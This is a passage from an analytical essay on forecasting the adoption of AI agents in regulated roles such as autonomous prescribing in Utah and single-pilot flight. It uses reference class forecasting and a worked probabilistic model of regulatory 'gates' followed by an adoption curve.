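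The speed of consumer adoption is a reasonable guide to how quickly professionals will start consulting AI. How quickly they will stop checking its output is a separate question. Adoption surveys don't measure this, because they count a doctor as a user whether she reads all of the output or none of it.

### Getting it right every time

Professionals who check an AI's work can tolerate some mistakes. A regulator deciding whether to let the AI work without a professional needs to know how often it gets the same kind of case right, including when patients describe it differently.

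Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always failed the same 3%, it would get the other 97% right every time, however often the test was repeated. If it made its mistakes at random, it would get only about 86% of the questions right five times in a row (0.97^5).

A regulator could bar the first model from handling the drugs or conditions it gets wrong. That wouldn't work for the second model, because its errors don't fall on a fixed list of cases. A test that includes each question only once can't distinguish the two models.

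Utah's rules for new prescriptions test consistency directly. To move past the first stage, a system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, without missing a single "hard stop" (a condition, such as pregnancy, that rules out treatment). If 100 of the patients had a hard stop, a system that caught each one 97% of the time would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. At 99.9%, it would have about a 90% chance.

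Companies can meet that standard by leaving less to the AI. Utah expects future systems that write new prescriptions to enforce their limits with fixed rules. Ordinary code that blocks patients who report being pregnant, for example, does so consistently. Fixed rules work for acne, where the list of exclusions is short. They would be far harder to rely on for an agent that had to treat any hospital patient, so strict tests are likely to favour narrow agents for some time.

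Some mistakes will still get through. In the trials of new prescriptions, Utah requires companies to report any severe patient harm within 24 hours, after which a doctor must again approve every prescription. That protects patients only if the company learns of the harm, and a patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream may stop using it and tell nobody.

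## Choosing a better reference class, with a worked forecast

Reference class forecasting predicts an outcome from past cases, but the forecaster still has to choose the cases. Utah's prescription-renewal system is a website to patients, while a medical board would see a machine that does part of a doctor's job. A forecaster who compares it with ChatGPT would expect it to reach 30% of its possible users within two and a half years. The eye-screening software and Sedasys, the sedation machine, suggest much slower adoption. The software had reached fewer than 5% of diabetic patients after five years, and Sedasys reached a handful of hospitals before its maker withdrew it.

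### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case itself, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely mostly on singular information, even when it is limited and unreliable.

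This makes plans too optimistic. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each problem is unlikely, but if there were ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance, the builders would avoid all of them only about 35% of the time. Someone who thinks through the plan step by step tends to miss this. Asking how long such buildings usually take avoids the mistake, because the past figures already include the delays.

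Kahneman and Tversky propose five steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, estimates the average and spread of their outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, and judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. Finally, the forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average, and further if past estimates were poor. Suppose hospital technologies took an average of eight years to reach half of hospitals, and an expert thinks a new agent needs only two. If experts' estimates have had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect, the corrected estimate is 8 − 0.3 × (8 − 2), or 6.2 years.

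In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled how comparable teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. A forecast for an AI agent also needs a figure like that 40%, the chance that the agent never comes into use, which an average of successful products leaves out.

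In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost on average about 45% more than forecast and carried about half the expected passengers. British officials adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. Planners who use it raise their estimates based on past overruns. For rail, they add about 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a 90% chance, according to *Reference class forecasting* by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues.

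Some forecasts are deliberately too optimistic. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, argues that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo underestimated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. The outside view helps against both honest and dishonest optimism because it ignores the forecaster's story about the new case. But a company that sells AI agents could still slant a forecast by choosing a favorable reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the similar projects people recall easily are typically the successful ones, and smartphones and HDTV are easy to recall for the same reason.

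### Does the method improve forecasts?

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Cantarelli and colleagues have since reviewed 61 papers on it and found the evidence generally positive but mixed. In Turkey the method improved cost forecasts for public buildings. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from it because its existing forecasts were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, and that the projects would have been no better economically overall.

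Most of this evidence is about the cost of building things, where planners have records of many similar projects. One earlier review found no statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. The method's success with roads and bridges is therefore weak evidence that it would work for AI agents.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a problem closer to predicting when a regulator will give permission. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts without help were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new one. Forecasts derived from these lists were right 46% of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the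 closest, accuracy was 60%, though such experts might have forecast better by any method.

### Many classes for one case

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that a forecaster can usually place a case in several reference classes. A new novel belongs with the author's other books, with books on the same topic and with hardback novels in general. The widest class has the most data but mixes very different books. The author's own books are more alike, but there are few of them and the new one may fall outside their range. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, the classes give different answers, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one.

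With enough data, a forecaster can test which reference class predicts best. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) uses the records of many companies to find which features best predict a company's growth, then builds the class from companies that are similar on those features. Only about one in ten companies in Amazon's class had grown as fast as the most optimistic analyst forecast for Amazon. This approach won't work for high-stakes automation, because there are perhaps a dozen well-documented cases, from very different industries.

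Fusion power has the same difficulty, since nobody has built a fusion power plant. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who argue that forecasters should compare fusion plants with other kinds of projects that are similarly new and complex. An AI agent could likewise be grouped with aircraft or sedation machines if the same obstacles would slow its adoption.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest another way around the problem, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are comparable. For automation, a forecaster could look at how far past forecasts missed. The forecasts of how many robots America would have in 1990 were between 1.4 and 4.1 times too high, and most of the dated promises about driverless cars slipped by years. But the robot forecasts all missed for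 much the same reasons, so they are closer to one case than to seven, which is too little evidence to justify dividing every AI forecast by three.

### Six questions for matching a role to past cases

The histories of devices, aircraft, robots and cars suggest six questions to ask about a new role. When use can begin depends mostly on who must approve the system, who pays for it, and who is liable for its errors. How fast use grows afterwards depends mostly on whether equipment has to be replaced and whether a mandate exists. Whether a person stays in charge affects both, because an assistive system usually needs fewer permissions and fits more easily into existing work.

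| Question | Doctor's note-taker | Autonomous prescriber | Replacement for an airline's second pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must approve it? | Mainly the hospital or clinic | The state and, in principle, the FDA | Aviation regulators |
| Who pays? | The hospital or clinic | The patient, in Utah | The airline, which saves on pilots |
| Who is liable? | Mainly the doctor who signs the note | The company and the named doctor, untested in court | Probably the airline and the manufacturer |
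| Does a person stay in charge? | Yes | Less at each stage | Yes, but alone for part of the flight |
| Must equipment be replaced? | No | No | Probably some of the cockpit |
| Is there a mandate? | No | No | Yes, but for keeping the second pilot |

The answers for note-taking software are closest to those for the Epic sepsis alarm, which many American hospitals adopted. Both leave the decision to a doctor, and neither needs its own payment from an insurer. A health worker interviewed by Yu and Talwalkar found it much easier to contemplate AI for low-stakes administrative work than for decisions about patients. Note-taking software therefore already faces few barriers, and the recent speed of AI adoption among businesses, with a takeover time of about nine years, is a reasonable guide to how fast it will spread. However, the alarm had the extra advantage of coming inside software the hospitals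 already used.

The prescriber is harder to match. It takes over a decision, as the eye-screening software does, and like Sedasys it has to prove itself under supervision before the supervision relaxes. But it doesn't have to wait for insurers. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that patients pay $4 a renewal. At that price, a doctor who spent three minutes checking each one would bring in at most $80 an hour, before the company's other costs. Doctronic probably can't make much money from renewals until its doctors check only a sample, so it has a strong reason to press for the next phase.

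Others are pushing against autonomous renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A short trial that counts safety incidents could easily miss that harm. Public Citizen, a campaign group, wants every renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician. Such a rule could leave the system in use as an assistant for years while blocking autonomous use.

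Removing the second pilot would probably take longer than removing the flight engineer, the obvious comparison, because cockpits without an engineer still had two pilots.

Six questions can also fit the past too well. Even if each had only two answers, there would be 64 combinations and about a dozen cases to compare them with. The questions help rule out a bad match, such as using smartphone adoption to forecast AI prescribing, but they can't give a precise date.

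### A gate followed by a curve

A simple model can combine the wait for permission with the spread that follows. It forecasts the share of routine prescription renewals that an agent decides without a doctor approving each one. The share is zero until agents get permission, which has a 15% chance of happening in each year they still lack it. After that, the share grows by 10 percentage points a year and levels off at 50%, since some patients will want a doctor and the system will refer others to one. All of these inputs are illustrative.

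The share to expect in year t is the sum, over every year k in which the gate might open, of the probability that it opens in that year times the share reached t − k years later:

expected share(t) = Σ P(k) × S(t − k), for k = 1 to t

P(k) is 0.15 × 0.85^(k − 1), because the gate has to stay shut for k − 1 years and then open in year k. S(n) is the share n years after opening, which is 10n% up to the ceiling of 50%. The sum for year 5 is as follows.

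| Gate opens in | Probability | Share in year 5 | Contribution to the expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 15.0% | 40% | 6.0 points |
| Year 2 | 12.8% | 30% | 3.8 points |
| Year 3 | 10.8% | 20% | 2.2 points |
| Year 4 | 9.2% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Year 5 | 7.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Later or never | 44.4% | 0% | 0 |

The expected share is about 13% in year 5 and about 34% in year 10. If there were no gate and the curve started immediately, the share would be 50% in both years.

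Faster spread only partly offsets the wait for the gate to open. Even if use jumped to 50% on the day it opened, the expected share in year 5 would be 28%. The curve is also optimistic, because it reaches 50% in five years, while a household product on Epoch AI's trend lines takes about 12. On those lines, the share in year 10 would be between 10% and 30% even if the gate opened next year.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability (2026)*, a theoretical study of which jobs AI could take over, gives another reason to expect a jump instead of a smooth start. In its model, a firm uses more AI until the extra productivity no longer covers the extra liability. The model assumes that the penalty for an error is far higher in riskier classes of work, so the most profitable level of use changes in steps. The paper derives these steps from that assumption and does not measure them.

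The expected share of 13% in year 5 averages two very different outcomes. There is a 44% chance that the gate is still shut and nobody is using the system. If the gate has opened, the average share is about 23%, or 40% if it opened in the first year. A hospital that planned its staffing around 13% would be preparing for an outcome less likely than no use at all.

The average would be a much better forecast if there were many separate gates. If 50 states of equal size each decided for themselves, with a 15% chance of opening each year, some would open early and others late, so the national share in year 5 would usually be within about four points of 13%. Licensing decisions are partly like this, but a federal court ruling that software can't prescribe would be a single gate for the whole country.

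Three cases offer a rough check on the 15%. The eye-screening software waited four years for national payment, and Sedasys waited five for FDA approval. Europe's proposal to fly with one pilot in the cruise is still waiting, three years after formal rulemaking began. Two successes in 12 years of waiting come to about 17% a year. Leaving out the proposal because it hasn't succeeded would raise the figure to 22%, but that would repeat the mistake of charting only the products that became popular. With just two successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 60% a year, so other values are worth trying.

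| Chance of opening each year | Expected share, year 5 | Expected share, year 10 | Still shut after 5 years | Still shut after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 13% | 34% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 22% | 45% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 49% | 3% | 0.1% |

The expected share in year 5 depends heavily on the gate. Raising the annual chance that it opens from 5% to 30% multiplies the expected share by more than four. The ceiling has no effect in year 5, because even with the earliest opening the share has reached only 40% by then. By year 10 the ceiling matters more than the gate, because with an annual chance of 30% or higher the gate has almost certainly opened and use is close to 50%.

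The forecast for the second pilot needs different inputs. EASA has postponed its decision to 2030, so the chance of approval is close to zero until then. Suppose it is 15% a year from 2030, and that airlines need new aircraft to fly with one pilot in the cruise. Fly-by-wire jets took 37 years to reach 59% of flights, or about 1.6 points a year. If single-pilot cruise spreads at that rate once approved, its expected share of flights in 2036 is about 4%. If airlines could adapt their existing cockpits, it would spread much faster after approval, but the wait for approval would be the same.

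### When several gates open together

Few roles have only one gate. An agent may need a change in the law, an insurer's agreement to pay and somebody willing to bear the liability. The forecast then depends on whether those decisions are connected. If three gates open independently, each with a 15% chance a year, the chance that all three are open within five years is only 17%, and the expected share is 2% in year 5 and 16% in year 10. If one event opens all three, the expected share is the same as for a single gate, 13% in year 5 and 34% in year 10.

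People who expect fast adoption can reasonably object that treating the gates as independent makes the forecast far too slow. In a pandemic or a severe shortage of doctors, a government could relax licensing, pay for the service and protect companies from lawsuits in the same week. Utah did something similar without an emergency. A single agreement set aside state licensing rules for Doctronic, patients paid directly, and the Associated Press reported that the FDA had signalled it would not interfere.

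The model can include emergencies as a shared shock by keeping the three separate gates and adding a 5% chance each year of an event that opens all of them at once. The chance that all three are open within five years then rises from 17% to 36%, and the expected share rises to 6% in year 5 and 26% in year 10. An event that happens on average once in twenty years therefore affects the forecast more than most of the detail about individual gates. The outside view is weakest here, because an outcome with no precedent doesn't appear in any reference class.

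Unlike an emergency, competition builds pressure over time. A hospital chain or a state that sees a rival cutting costs with agents has more reason to act each year. Suppose a single gate's annual chance of opening starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points every year. The chance that the gate is still shut after five years is 44%, the same as with a constant 15% annual chance of opening. After ten years it is 3%, compared with 20% under the constant rate. The expected share is lower than under the constant rate at first, at 9% in year 5, and higher later, at 39% in year 10. If the pressure on a gate is growing, five years without it opening would therefore be poor evidence that it will stay shut.

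Gates can also close. One closed this year for American pilots who flew certain jets alone, and Doctronic's permission ends unless Utah renews it. Suppose a single gate, once open, has a 5% chance each year of closing for good. That lowers the expected share from 13% to 11% in year 5 and from 34% to 24% in year 10, when more of the gates that opened early have had time to close.
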